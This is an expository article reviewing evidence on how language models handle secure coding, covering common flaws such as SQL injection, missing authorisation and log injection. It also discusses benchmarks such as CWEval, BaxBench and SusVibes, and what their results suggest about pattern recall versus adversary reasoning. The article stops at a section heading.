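# Evidence on how language models handle secure coding

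## What secure coding requires, and two explanations of a model's skill

Secure coding means writing programs that follow their owner's rules even when someone attacks them. Language models, which learn from huge collections of text and source code to predict what comes next, now do a good deal of everyday programming. A model may answer a single request with a single piece of code, or it may work as a coding agent that can read files, edit them and run commands in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code). Either way, the code may end up on a machine that strangers can reach.

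How well a model's code resists attack depends partly on the kind of ability that produced it. A model that remembers known mistakes can avoid similar ones, while a model that can work out what an attacker could do should also be able to write secure programs unlike anything in its training data.

### Why working code can be insecure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is an input or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability. Programs with serious vulnerabilities can work well for years because programmers usually rely on functional tests, which hardly check for vulnerabilities. In these tests, programmers pick some inputs, write down the output each should give, and compare it with what the program produces. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language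 Models for Code*, distinguish this functional correctness from security correctness, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services under attack.

Functional tests establish that a program gives the right result for inputs the programmer chose, whereas a security claim is that no input or sequence of inputs an attacker could send leads to a forbidden result. One counterexample refutes that claim. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "a negative kind of requirement" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and pointed out that it is hard to prove, since one must show that the designer anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use won't expose security flaws either, because ordinary users don't try improper ways of using the program.

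A text field holding twenty printable characters admits about 4 × 10³⁹ different strings, and a test suite might try fifty. That is enough for most purposes, because similar inputs tend to behave alike and a fault that only one string in a trillion triggers will hardly ever trouble anybody by accident. An attacker, however, searches for that string. In the foreword to *Security Engineering*, the cryptographer Schneier makes the same distinction between reliable software, which has to survive random faults, and secure software, which has to survive an intelligent adversary who wants the worst failure at the worst moment.

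### A flaw with a familiar look: SQL injection

Security specialists classify vulnerabilities by the kind of mistake behind them, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry describes a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is one occurrence of such a mistake in one product. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces the CWE to an earlier list that grouped more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into roughly 290 types. *CWE List Version 5.0* has 956 entries.

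Entry 89 is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose that a website lets each user search a table of items, and that users may see only the items they own. The following lines adapt the example in MITRE's *CWE-89* to Python:

```python
query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user +
         "' AND name = '" + wanted + "'")
db.execute(query)
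```

The program glues fixed pieces of SQL to whatever the user typed. If the user wiley searches for `lamp`, the database receives a sensible command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND name = 'lamp'
```

Tests with lamps, chairs and items that don't exist would all pass. Now wiley types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quote mark after "lamp" closes the string early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

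```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND name = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row matches if it is wiley's lamp or if 'a' equals 'a'. The second condition is always true, so the site returns everybody's items. On database servers that accept several commands at once, a slightly different string would delete the whole table.

The standard repair keeps the command and the data apart. The programmer writes the command with placeholders and passes the values separately:

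```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?",
           (user, wanted))
```

The database now looks for an item whose name is literally `lamp' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, lists this method first among its defences. Filtering out suspicious characters is a worse fix. MITRE notes that the surname O'Reilly contains a quote mark, so a program that strips quote marks stores the wrong name.

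Finding this flaw in a program doesn't require understanding the program. In 2008, according to the same entry, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with one attack string that worked against many different programs. The vulnerable code also has a recognisable pattern, in which a plus sign joins a fragment of SQL to a value from outside the program. Static analysis, which searches source code for known insecure constructions without running it, can often detect this pattern, and so could a model whose training data included a few thousand examples.

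### A flaw that no line reveals: missing authorisation

Other vulnerabilities have no such look. MITRE's *CWE-862* covers missing authorisation, where a program never checks whether the person asking may have what they ask for. One of its examples is a message board on which users write to each other privately. In simplified form:

```python
user = log_in(request)        # stops here if the password is wrong
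message = db.execute("SELECT * FROM messages WHERE id = ?",
                     (request["id"],))
show(message)
```

Each line of the program is acceptable on its own. The program checks the password and uses a placeholder, so the trick with the quote mark fails. But any logged-in user can change the message number in the request from 41 to 42 and read someone else's letter. Saltzer and Schroeder singled out this case, in which the intruder is an otherwise legitimate user, as the biggest complication in shared systems.

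The fix is a single comparison between the message's recipient and the user. The program needs it because messages are private, a fact that appears nowhere in these lines. On a public noticeboard, the same code would be correct. MITRE mentions that this weakness can arise when a developer turns a single-user application into one for many users. The old code becomes vulnerable without being changed, because other people now use the application.

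Automatic tools struggle for the same reason. Static analysis can spot the usual authorisation libraries, but it has trouble with custom schemes and may wrongly flag a page that the designers meant to be public. A tool that runs the program can list the pages that lack a check, but somebody still has to decide whether each missing check breaks the rules of the business. The problem is common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorisation fourth, up from ninth a year earlier, and SQL injection second.

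### Pattern recall and adversary reasoning

Pattern recall and adversary reasoning could each explain how a model writes secure code or finds flaws. Pattern recall means applying a learned association between how code looks and a known kind of flaw or fix. For example, a model may associate SQL text next to a plus sign with "injection", and "injection" with placeholders. Adversary reasoning means working out what someone with particular access and aims could do to this program, and what must be true to stop them. In the message board example, the model would recognize that the user controls the message number, trace the number to the database, find that no step ties it to the user, and conclude that the program must check that the user is the recipient before showing anything.

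Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframe was busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdrew money with his own PIN, without breaking the encryption. A reviewer had to ask what a cardholder could rewrite to see the problem, because looking for weak encryption would have turned up nothing.

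Human experts use both recall and reasoning. Anderson and Needham list rules of thumb drawn from past failures, such as naming the parties explicitly in any message whose meaning depends on who they are, and they regard these rules as complementary to formal proof. They write that a designer can always check for "the old familiar sins", but that now and then someone comes up with "a new and pernicious twist". For example, one attack on a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978 went unnoticed for seventeen years. Once such an attack is public, it joins the rules of thumb, and the next reviewer can remember it. Whether finding a flaw takes recall or reasoning therefore depends on what a person, or a model, has already seen.

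It also means that no kind of flaw tests only one of the two explanations. Missing authorisation, for example, has its own CWE number, and a model could have learned to add an ownership check wherever a program takes a record number from a request. That habit would fix the message board, but it would also needlessly restrict access to the noticeboard.

### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations concern what happens inside a model, so the evidence has to come from situations where they lead to different behaviour. Five kinds of test provide such situations.

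| Test | If the skill is pattern recall | If the skill is adversary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar programs | Success falls as program and flaw grow less like published examples | Success depends mainly on how hard the attack is to work out |
| Semantics-preserving changes | Verdicts shift when names or layout change | Verdicts stay the same |
| Patched pairs | Both versions tend to get the same verdict, above all when they differ little | The model flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one, however small the edit |
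| Insecure code nearby | New code takes over the flaw | New code is secure whatever surrounds it |
| Writing compared with reviewing | The model writes a flaw and condemns the same code on review | The code it writes and its verdict on that code agree |

These are tendencies. A model might use recall to find a suspicious spot and reasoning to check it, much as people do, and its results would then fall between the columns.

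The test with unfamiliar programs should use flaws that come from the program's own rules, because new programs are full of old mistakes. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter whose designers protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff code, so a forged tariff of a fraction of a cent kept the meter running almost forever. Finding that flaw requires knowing what a tariff does to a meter. Failure on this test is harder to interpret than success, since an unfamiliar program may use a library that the model has no information about, and a good reasoner would have trouble with that too.

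A semantics-preserving change is an edit, such as renaming variables, that alters how code looks but not what it does. An attack that worked before the edit still works afterwards, so if a model's verdict flips, it must have rested on something other than the attack. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test whether a model's explanation rests on the logic of the vulnerability or on surface features. Although a flipped verdict is good evidence against reasoning, a stable one is only weak evidence for it, because a model trained on many variants of a flaw may have learned a pattern general enough to match the code even after the names change.

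Patched pairs test the reverse case, in which two snippets look nearly alike but behave differently. Each pair contains a vulnerable piece of code and its repaired version, which often differ by a line or two. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, describe how a pattern matcher should perform. It should score well when the harmless examples are unrelated code and far worse when they are the repaired versions, and its accuracy should depend on how much text the repair changed. Scoring by complete pairs makes the drop visible. A model that calls everything vulnerable classifies half of the snippets correctly but gets no pair right, and one that flags snippets at random can expect to get at most a quarter of the pairs right. Some repairs, however, are themselves recognizable patterns. A model can prefer a placeholder to a plus sign without understanding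 what an attacker could do, so the informative pairs are those in which the repair moves a check or changes a comparison.

Insecure code nearby matters because a model continues the code it is given. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) advise developers to put secure library functions in the prompt because, they write, models "follow the path that the prompt or the library offers". If so, a model should be more likely to build a query by joining strings when the file is full of queries built that way. A model that copies the flaw did not apply what it had learned about it, but it may still know about the flaw and have matched the existing style because developers usually want that.

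The last comparison is between writing and reviewing. Siddiq and colleagues have a model generate code and then, in a separate request, ask it for the probability that the code is secure. If the model relies on recall, its code and its rating can easily disagree, since it recalls typical search pages when asked for a search page and articles about security when it sees the word "secure". But a model that reasons well might also skip the security analysis while writing if nobody asked about attackers, as hurried programmers do. Agreement doesn't establish skill either, since a model can write a flaw and then approve it. The comparison is informative only alongside an independent check of whether the code is secure.

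### Results that fit both explanations

A correct repair of a textbook flaw is the clearest example of a result that fits both explanations. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) includes a test of 21 short programs, each with one well-known vulnerability. Two text searches judge each repair, one checking that the insecure construction is gone and the other that the expected secure one has appeared. A model can pass by memorising "replace the plus sign with a placeholder" or by working out the attack from scratch, though a model that works out the attack may choose an unusual but sound repair, which the second search could mark as a failure. The test is still useful for measuring whether a model fixes common mistakes.

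A fluent explanation doesn't show that a model has found the flaw either. Published explanations of SQL injection are common, and a model can reproduce one for code that has a different flaw. Lu and colleagues therefore count an answer as a success only if the verdict is right and the explanation identifies the actual cause.

Harder tasks reduce the problem but don't remove it. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), contestants break a prepared target to reveal a secret string, the flag, which can take many steps. But some targets contain familiar flaws in new settings, and contestants often publish their solutions afterwards. If those solutions were in the model's training data, the model may be reproducing a published solution when it carries out a long, clever-looking attack. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in training data, can make recall look like reasoning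 even on tasks that were hard to solve the first time.

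## Testing code that a model writes from a description

The most direct test of secure coding is to describe a program to a model, have the model write it, and check whether the code works and whether it withstands attack. Most published figures on the security of AI-written code come from tests like this. They depend heavily on the wording of the task and on the security oracle, the check used to decide whether code counts as secure.

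### Setting the task

A useful task has a secure solution and an insecure one that both meet its description. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven AI tools 81 descriptions of this kind in *Security of LLM-generated Code*. One describes a web page that takes a picture's name from the web address, opens the file of that name in a folder called `images`, and sends it to the browser. Google's Gemini wrote code that does exactly this, without checking where the path leads. A visitor who requests `../../etc/passwd` gets the server's list of user accounts, because `..` means the folder above. This flaw is path traversal (CWE-22). IBM's watsonx answered the same description with a library function, `send_from_directory`, that serves files only from the given folder. Both programs would pass a functional test that only requests a picture in the folder, such as `cat.png`.

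Testers deliberately leave security out of the description because they want to measure what developers get when they simply ask for a feature. Some descriptions still include the security measure being tested. In Morkonda and colleagues' set, every task about badly protected passwords includes an instruction to hash the password, which means storing it in a scrambled form from which nobody can easily recover the original. A few also specify the hashing method. A model can pass those tasks just by following instructions.

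The design goes back to Pearce and colleagues in 2021. They built scenarios around MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete unfinished programs in C and Python. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. This figure, which people still quote, comes from testing a 2021 model on tasks where mistakes are likely, so it doesn't estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable.

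Testers also ask for each program several times, because a model picks each word partly at random. The same description can yield a secure program one time and an insecure one the next, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how often either happens.

### Deciding whether the code is secure

Static analysis takes the least effort of the ways to check generated code for flaws, but it can miss many of them. GitHub's tool CodeQL, for example, turns source code into a database and runs queries on it, such as a search for paths that lead from user input to a file name. SecurityEval's creators tested Copilot on their set of prompts, which covers 75 kinds of flaw. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18.46% of the samples, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%.

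Other static tools do better. The detector in CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, catches 79% of the flaws that people labelled by hand. But a static tool can find only the flaws that somebody has written a rule for. Morkonda and colleagues used CodeQL to look for twelve kinds of flaw, and it found nothing for six of them, in three cases because it had no query. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to look for those six. That fills the gap, but the test then relies on the ability it is meant to measure, a language model's grasp of secure coding. Static tools also flag code that nobody can exploit, because they never run the program.

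Manual review finds more vulnerabilities and doesn't require rules, but it is too slow for the thousands of programs that repeated sampling produces. Reviewers also don't always agree on what counts as secure enough.

The third option is to run the program and attack it. *BAXBENCH* (2025), by Vero and colleagues, does this with whole applications. The model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server, from a formal list of the requests it must answer. Each of 28 applications is written in each of 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. The testers start each program in isolation and send it ordinary requests, followed by attacks that security experts wrote. For a calculator application, a functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the answer is 5, while an attack sends a piece of code and checks whether the server runs it.

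A successful attack is strong evidence that a program is insecure, and the same attack can be used on programs in any language. But a program that survives may still be vulnerable to other attacks, so the share of programs that survive is only an upper limit on the share that are secure, and the true share may be much lower. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) describes a pipeline in which GPT-5 writes new tests and attacks for the same 28 applications. The pipeline keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable program and fails against a repaired version, which GPT-5 writes without seeing the attack. The new attacks showed more than twice as many programs to be insecure as the experts' attacks had. In six applications, they covered kinds of flaw that the experts had left out. For a file search service, for instance, the experts had tried only path traversal, while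 the pipeline also tried to make the server run operating system commands.

The researchers read all 71 new attacks and found one faulty. The new attacks and the experts' attacks each caught flaws that the other missed. Across 2,227 working programs, the new attacks missed 164 that the experts' attacks had exposed, mostly because none of them tested for passwords stored in plain text.

Attacks can also be unfair. Some try to exhaust the server's memory or processor time with huge inputs, although the description never says how much the program should handle. Von Arx and colleagues judged many of these attacks spurious, in their own set and in BaxBench, and left them out of their main results.

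### Scoring function and security together

SecurityEval and CyberSecEval don't check whether the code works, so a model could get full marks on them by writing empty functions, which have no vulnerabilities. This matters when training a model to write secure code, because the training methods often make the code more secure at the expense of some functionality.

CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, avoids this by testing the same program for both correctness and security. For each task, the model receives part of a source file with a function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use, and then writes the function's body. One set of tests checks the function on ordinary inputs, and another runs it on an input meant to trigger a particular security flaw. The tasks cover 31 kinds of flaw. Each task has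 two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that passes both sets, to confirm that the tests can distinguish secure code from code that works but is insecure.

Suppose that a model writes *n* programs for a task, that *p* of them pass the functional tests, and that *b* of them pass both the functional and the security tests. Two scores estimate how likely the model is to succeed at least once if it gets *k* attempts:

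```
func@k      =  average over all tasks of  1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)
func-sec@k  =  average over all tasks of  1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)
gap at k    =  func@k − func-sec@k
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. The fraction in the first line is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* all fail, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one works. The functionality-security gap is the difference between the two scores.

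If a model writes 100 programs for one task, and 90 work and 20 of those 90 are also secure, then func@1 is 0.90 and func-sec@1 is 0.20, so the gap between them is 0.70. With ten attempts, func@10 is practically 1, because a random draw would fail only if it picked exactly the ten programs that don't work. The chance that ten random programs include no secure one is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or about 0.095. That makes func-sec@10 about 0.905 and the gap about 0.095.

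Both gaps come from the same hundred programs. With one attempt, the gap is the chance that a developer who accepts the first answer gets code that works but has a security hole. (Experiments with developers address whether they do accept it.) With ten attempts, it is the chance that the model offers at least one program that works but none that is also secure. The ten-attempt gap is smaller, but that helps a developer only if someone can tell which of the ten programs is secure.

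Scores for many attempts are still useful because they separate two kinds of weakness that look the same at one attempt. For example, two models might both write code that always works. The first writes secure code every time on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest, while the second writes secure code 80% of the time on every task. Both have a gap of 0.20 at one attempt. At ten attempts, the first model's gap is still 0.20, but the second's is almost zero. A gap that remains after many attempts therefore suggests that the model rarely writes secure code for some tasks.

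The gap can also be misleading because a model can narrow it by getting worse at programming. GLM 4.7 Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has almost the same gap as the larger GLM 4.7, but only because its code works less often and is secure less often. The conditional vulnerability rate corrects for this by measuring the share of working programs that are insecure, (p − b) / p, which is 70/90 or 0.78 in the example. Researchers mostly use it to compare kinds of flaw and programming languages.

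### Whether newer models write safer code

Santos de Moura and colleagues used these measures in October 2026 to compare 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases of each family. They added no security hints to CWEval's prompts and had each model write 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, 380,800 in all.

In every family, the newest flagship model writes working and secure code more often than the oldest one does, but no family closes the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure. At one attempt, the gaps of the newest flagships run from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap alone can mislead because it can stay the same while security improves. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that work rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and the share that are also secure rose by about as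 much, more than in any other family, so the gap hardly changed. A developer who switched to the newer model would get many more secure programs, but 28 of every 100 programs would still work and have a security hole.

Progress is uneven between releases. OpenAI's gap narrowed from 0.30 to 0.13, but it was slightly narrower with GPT-5, the release in between. Small, cheap models usually do worse than the flagships of the same family. The small model had the wider gap in eight of the nine comparisons where the difference was statistically significant. Every family with public weights, which let anyone run the model, also narrowed its gap significantly on at least one measure.

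That last result contradicts an earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer*, in which Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same benchmark. They found that functional correctness had levelled off above 90%. The gap between function and security was closing only slowly for GPT and Claude, and Llama, the only family with public weights, had made no significant progress.

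Cannavale and colleagues' results show more improvement than their title suggests. They call the improvement of GPT and Claude marginal and cite a change of about 5 percentage points, which matches the change between the first two versions in each family. Over all four versions, the gap at ten attempts shrank by 21.6 points for GPT, to about 10 points, and by 12.9 points for Claude. The measure also hides progress. They drew ten programs per task and reported the score for ten attempts, so a task counts as solved if any of the ten programs is secure. A model that went from one secure program in ten to nine in ten would show no improvement. The later study suggests that Llama can't represent all models with public weights, since DeepSeek, which also publishes its weights, narrowed its gap about as consistently as OpenAI.

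Veracode, a company that sells software for finding vulnerabilities, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that the average security pass rate of more than 100 models is 56% and "hasn't moved" in four years. Six of the eleven models that Veracode tested in summer 2026 scored between 50% and 53%, so the lack of change isn't explained by pooling old models with new ones, which makes an average slow to move. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%.

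The test's design also helps explain the overall score. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks that cover four kinds of flaw. Models passed 82% of the tasks on SQL injection and 86% of those on outdated encryption, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting (putting a visitor's text into a web page so that other visitors' browsers run it as a program) and 13% of those on log injection. The overall score combines these results, so it will stay near the middle until models get better at avoiding cross-site scripting and log injection.

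The studies agree on log injection, which almost no model avoids in CWEval either, but disagree on cross-site scripting. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran attacks on CWEval programs and found that the rate of insecure code had fallen to zero for OpenAI's flagship models and substantially for Google's. The studies differ in their tasks, sets of models and methods of judging the code. Veracode uses its own static analysis tool, which might not recognise a safe but unusual way of cleaning the input. Although Veracode writes of "code that works", its only check of this is that the syntax is valid, so a program that does the wrong thing can still pass.

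Veracode sells static analysis and concludes that companies should make it mandatory for AI-written code. That is no reason to think its numbers are false, but Veracode chose both the flaws and the headline. The update also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, passed 70–72% of the tasks. This result fits poorly with the flat trend.

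Contamination could make progress look larger than it is. CWEval came out before most of the models that researchers have tested on it, so its tasks may be in their training data. von Arx and colleagues used their pipeline to create 40 new applications in the style of BaxBench, which no model could have seen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model they tested, wrote working programs about as often on the new applications (83%) as on the old ones (81%). The share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 60% on the old applications to 36% on the new ones, and to 25% on the ten hardest. Memory of the old tasks may explain the drop, but the new applications also face the pipeline's stricter attacks and many are larger, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the old score was due to memory.

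### What the mistakes have in common

An average can't distinguish pattern recall from adversary reasoning, but the distribution of the mistakes offers some clues. Log injection is the most regular of them. A program keeps a log of the messages it receives, one per line, and the model writes something like this:

```python
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

An attacker sends a message containing a line break followed by text formatted as a log entry. The log then shows two entries, the second a forgery that might hide a break-in or blame it on somebody else. The fix is to remove line breaks from the message before logging it. In CWEval, nearly every working program from every model family, old or new, leaves them in. The result is almost the same for HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), in which line breaks in a visitor's input let the visitor write parts of the server's response.

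Veracode argues that models fail in this way because they lose track of user input that passes through many functions on its way to a log or a web page, whereas they can recognise a dangerous SQL query by how it looks. That may be true of large programs, but it can't explain CWEval's results, where the function receives the message as input and outputs it a few lines later. The fix isn't hard either, since GPT-5 removed the line breaks in more than half of its working programs for HTTP response splitting.

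Pattern recall explains the regularity more easily. Public code contains many log lines written like the one above, while warnings about SQL injection are common and recommend the placeholder. A model that reproduces common habits would therefore get SQL right and logs wrong. This explanation is still a plausible guess, because none of these studies counted examples in the training data.

Santos de Moura and colleagues found large differences between programming languages, and these are more informative. Web services in Go and Python are open to much the same attacks, so if a model worked out what an attacker might send, its success should depend on the attack and only a little on the language. The rates below are conditional vulnerability rates over all 32 models.

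| Task | Mostly insecure | Mostly secure | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a signed token (CWE-347) | Go (0.73), C (0.71) | Python (0.04) | The Python library insists that the programmer name the expected algorithm |
| Loading a YAML data file (CWE-502) | Python (0.80) | JavaScript (0.00) | The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, and the JavaScript loader is safe by default |
| Unpacking an archive (CWE-22) | C, C++, Python | Go | The C and C++ prompts include an extraction example with no path check |
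| Putting a user's name in a web page (CWE-79) | C | Python, Go | Python and Go need one library call, and in C the model must write the cleaning function itself |

Code in the prompt can strongly influence whether a model writes secure code. YAML is a text format for data, and the unsafe Python loader, which the prompt imports, can run code hidden in a YAML file. About one in five working programs use the safe loader instead, and those programs are always secure. Most of the rest use the unsafe loader. Likewise, the C and C++ programs that unpack archives copy the example in the prompt, including its failure to check whether a file would land outside the target folder. These programs repeat flaws from nearby code, as the recall explanation predicts, but the models may only have been matching what the developer seemed to want.

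Web pages in C give clearer evidence because the prompt contains no bad example to copy. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always cleans the user's name in Python and Go, but all of its working C programs are insecure. The insecure C programs in the study typically add the name to the page with `strcat(message, username)` without cleaning it. The danger to the visitor's browser is the same in all three languages, and a model that writes the cleaning step in Python has evidently learned about it. The model seems to have trouble applying the defence in C, where it takes about twenty lines of code instead of the familiar call used in Python. It appears to associate a kind of function with a library call. A model that judged the extra work out of proportion to the request would produce the same code, but it would be wrong about the risk.

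The signed tokens are weaker evidence than the large difference between the languages suggests. A signed token is a short message, such as "this is user 41", with a code attached that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The token also names the algorithm used to compute the code, and a careful program accepts only the algorithm it expects. The low failure rate in Python doesn't show that the models were careful, because the library refuses to decode a token until the programmer has named an algorithm. In Go and C, the failing programs do check the code with the key, but they accept any algorithm in the HMAC family. Forging a token under any of these algorithms still takes the key, so it isn't obvious what an attacker gains. Someone who reasoned through the attack might well accept any HMAC algorithm and fail the test, while a model that had memorised the rule "always fix the algorithm"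 would pass.

CWEval's Go prompts for unpacking archives contain no extraction example, and Go's library doesn't do the security check, yet most of the Go programs include a check that the model wrote itself. This result doesn't fit the idea that models take the easiest path. The models may have worked out the attack, or they may have learned the check from Go code in which it is common. CWEval has no variant of the task that would distinguish between these two explanations.

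Some security in older models was probably accidental. When asked for a function that searches a text, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search. The newest ones treat the search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This makes the function more versatile, but certain patterns take an extremely long time to run on certain texts. Because the caller supplies both the pattern and the text, an attacker can stall the server. Cannavale and colleagues give a similar explanation for a flaw in which C programs read past the end of their data. The oldest GPT and Claude models they tested hardly ever made this mistake, while the newest made it in every working program. They attribute the increase to more ambitious low-level code.

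CWEval tests several kinds of flaw with only one or two tasks each, so a striking rate for one flaw may reflect a quirk of one task's description. The uniform failure on log injection is better supported than most results, since it appears in all five languages and in Veracode's separate tasks.

### When the description never mentions an attacker

All these failures are excusable, because the description asked for a function that writes messages to a log and the model wrote one. Whether line breaks in a log are dangerous depends on who can send messages and who relies on the log, and some logs contain multi-line messages on purpose. Similarly, the message board in the previous section needed an ownership check only because its messages were private. A model might be able to reason well about attackers but see no sign that anybody wanted it to.

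Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, calls these specification failures and distinguishes them from capability failures, in which the model can't write the secure version at all. Security hints help to tell the two apart because they change the information the model has about the request but not its abilities. BaxBench has three versions of each prompt: one has no security reminder, one has a general reminder, and one has an "oracle" reminder that names the weaknesses the attacks will target. A developer couldn't write the oracle reminder without already knowing what would go wrong, and BaxBench uses it to estimate the most that prompting alone can achieve.

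On BaxBench's public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, produces correct and secure programs 56.1% of the time without a hint and 68.6% with the oracle reminder. Farinha repeated the comparison on a small scale, with one attempt at each of the 28 applications in a single framework. Without a hint, 26 programs worked and 17 of those were secure. With the oracle reminder, 27 worked and 23 were secure. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the prompt didn't specify the security requirements, but others remained even when it spelled out what to guard against.

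Farinha also tried a more realistic aid, a list of security requirements that a program selects from his own manual by matching words in the task description, without access to the tests. On another benchmark, DualGauge, a coding agent with Claude Opus 4.7 received such lists for 59 short Python tasks. The share of tasks on which it passed all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. It passed all 9 tests for log injection, the flaw that no model family avoids in CWEval, after passing none without the lists. The sample is tiny, another language model judged the results, and Farinha was testing his own manual, but the change in the log injection results is hard to attribute to chance.

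The same experiments revealed a problem with scoring function and security together. The number of DualGauge tasks that passed every functional and security test rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance. On BaxBench, when given the requirements, the model failed the functional tests for six applications that it had passed without them. Two of these failures were coding errors. In the other four, the program was stricter than the test expected. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another wouldn't start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplies. The benchmark counts these defensible security decisions as broken code. Functional tests can assume insecure behavior, so a more careful model will conflict with them more often.

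Hints help explain why models fail, but they are weak evidence of whether models reason about attackers. An oracle reminder names the flaw that the model would otherwise have to find by such reasoning, so the model only has to recall the standard defence and write it. Pattern recall therefore explains success with the reminder at least as well as reasoning does. A more informative prompt would describe who can reach the program and what they might want, and leave the model to find the flaw.

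Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the researcher Ilya Kabanov ran four recent models on 200 tasks. Some tasks were short snippets, and others were set in existing projects, where the model has much more to read than a description. The models produced code that worked and was free of the target flaw 24–36% of the time. The share rose to 43–49% when the models first had to write a threat model, which describes who might attack the program and how. A review after the code was written raised it further, to 47–56%. Checkmarx, a company that sells tools for securing code, paid for the study but had no control over its design.

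The models wrote the threat model themselves, so the gain suggests that they can work out some attacks when prompted but often don't do so otherwise. Writing about security first may also lead them to recall familiar defences without analysing the particular program. Kabanov's audit of individual cases complicates both explanations, because several times a model named exactly the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote the program without it. The omission in those cases can't be due to an unstated threat, since the model had just stated the threat.

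## Testing a coding agent inside an existing codebase

A coding agent that works in a repository can look up much of what a short description leaves out. If the message board from the first section were part of a larger project, the agent could find the code that makes messages private, see how other pages check who is making a request, and run the program to test its work. An insecure feature is therefore harder to blame on missing information. But the repository may also contain old vulnerabilities that look like examples to follow, and if the project is public, the model may have seen the code it is asked to write during training.

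### Turning a repaired vulnerability into a task

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the benchmark SusVibes from commits (recorded changes to a project) in which programmers fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. Vibe coding means asking for software in plain language and accepting the result with little review. For each task, the researchers go back to the version just before the fix and have an agent delete the feature that contained the vulnerability. A second agent reads the deleted code and writes a request for the missing feature, without mentioning security. A third checks the repaired code against the request. If the repair does anything that the request doesn't call for, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

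The agent under test receives the project with the feature missing, along with the request. The project's older tests then check whether the new code works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether it is secure. Before accepting a task, the researchers ran both sets on three versions of the project:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
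| Feature with the original flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Feature after the repair | Pass | Pass |

About 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities yielded 186 tasks. The tasks cover 79 kinds of flaw and come from 100 Python projects, which average 236,000 lines of code. A test written for one particular fix may reject other fixes that are just as safe, so people read every security test and rewrote any that rejected safe fixes.

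One task comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent must write `verify_password()`, which compares a password with the stored hash, a scrambled version of the correct password. Hashing is deliberately slow, and Django does it even for usernames that don't exist, so that attackers can't use response times to find out which accounts exist. Some real accounts have no usable password, and for these the repaired function does the same slow hashing and ignores the result. The open-source agent SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a version that rejects these logins immediately. Its function returns the correct result, but an attacker who times the response can tell that the account exists.

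*SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, varies this design by putting the agent at the point where a person originally introduced the flaw, which allows a fairer comparison between agents and people. Mistakes are likely in these tasks, as in the scenarios of Pearce and colleagues, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary code.

### How often working solutions are secure

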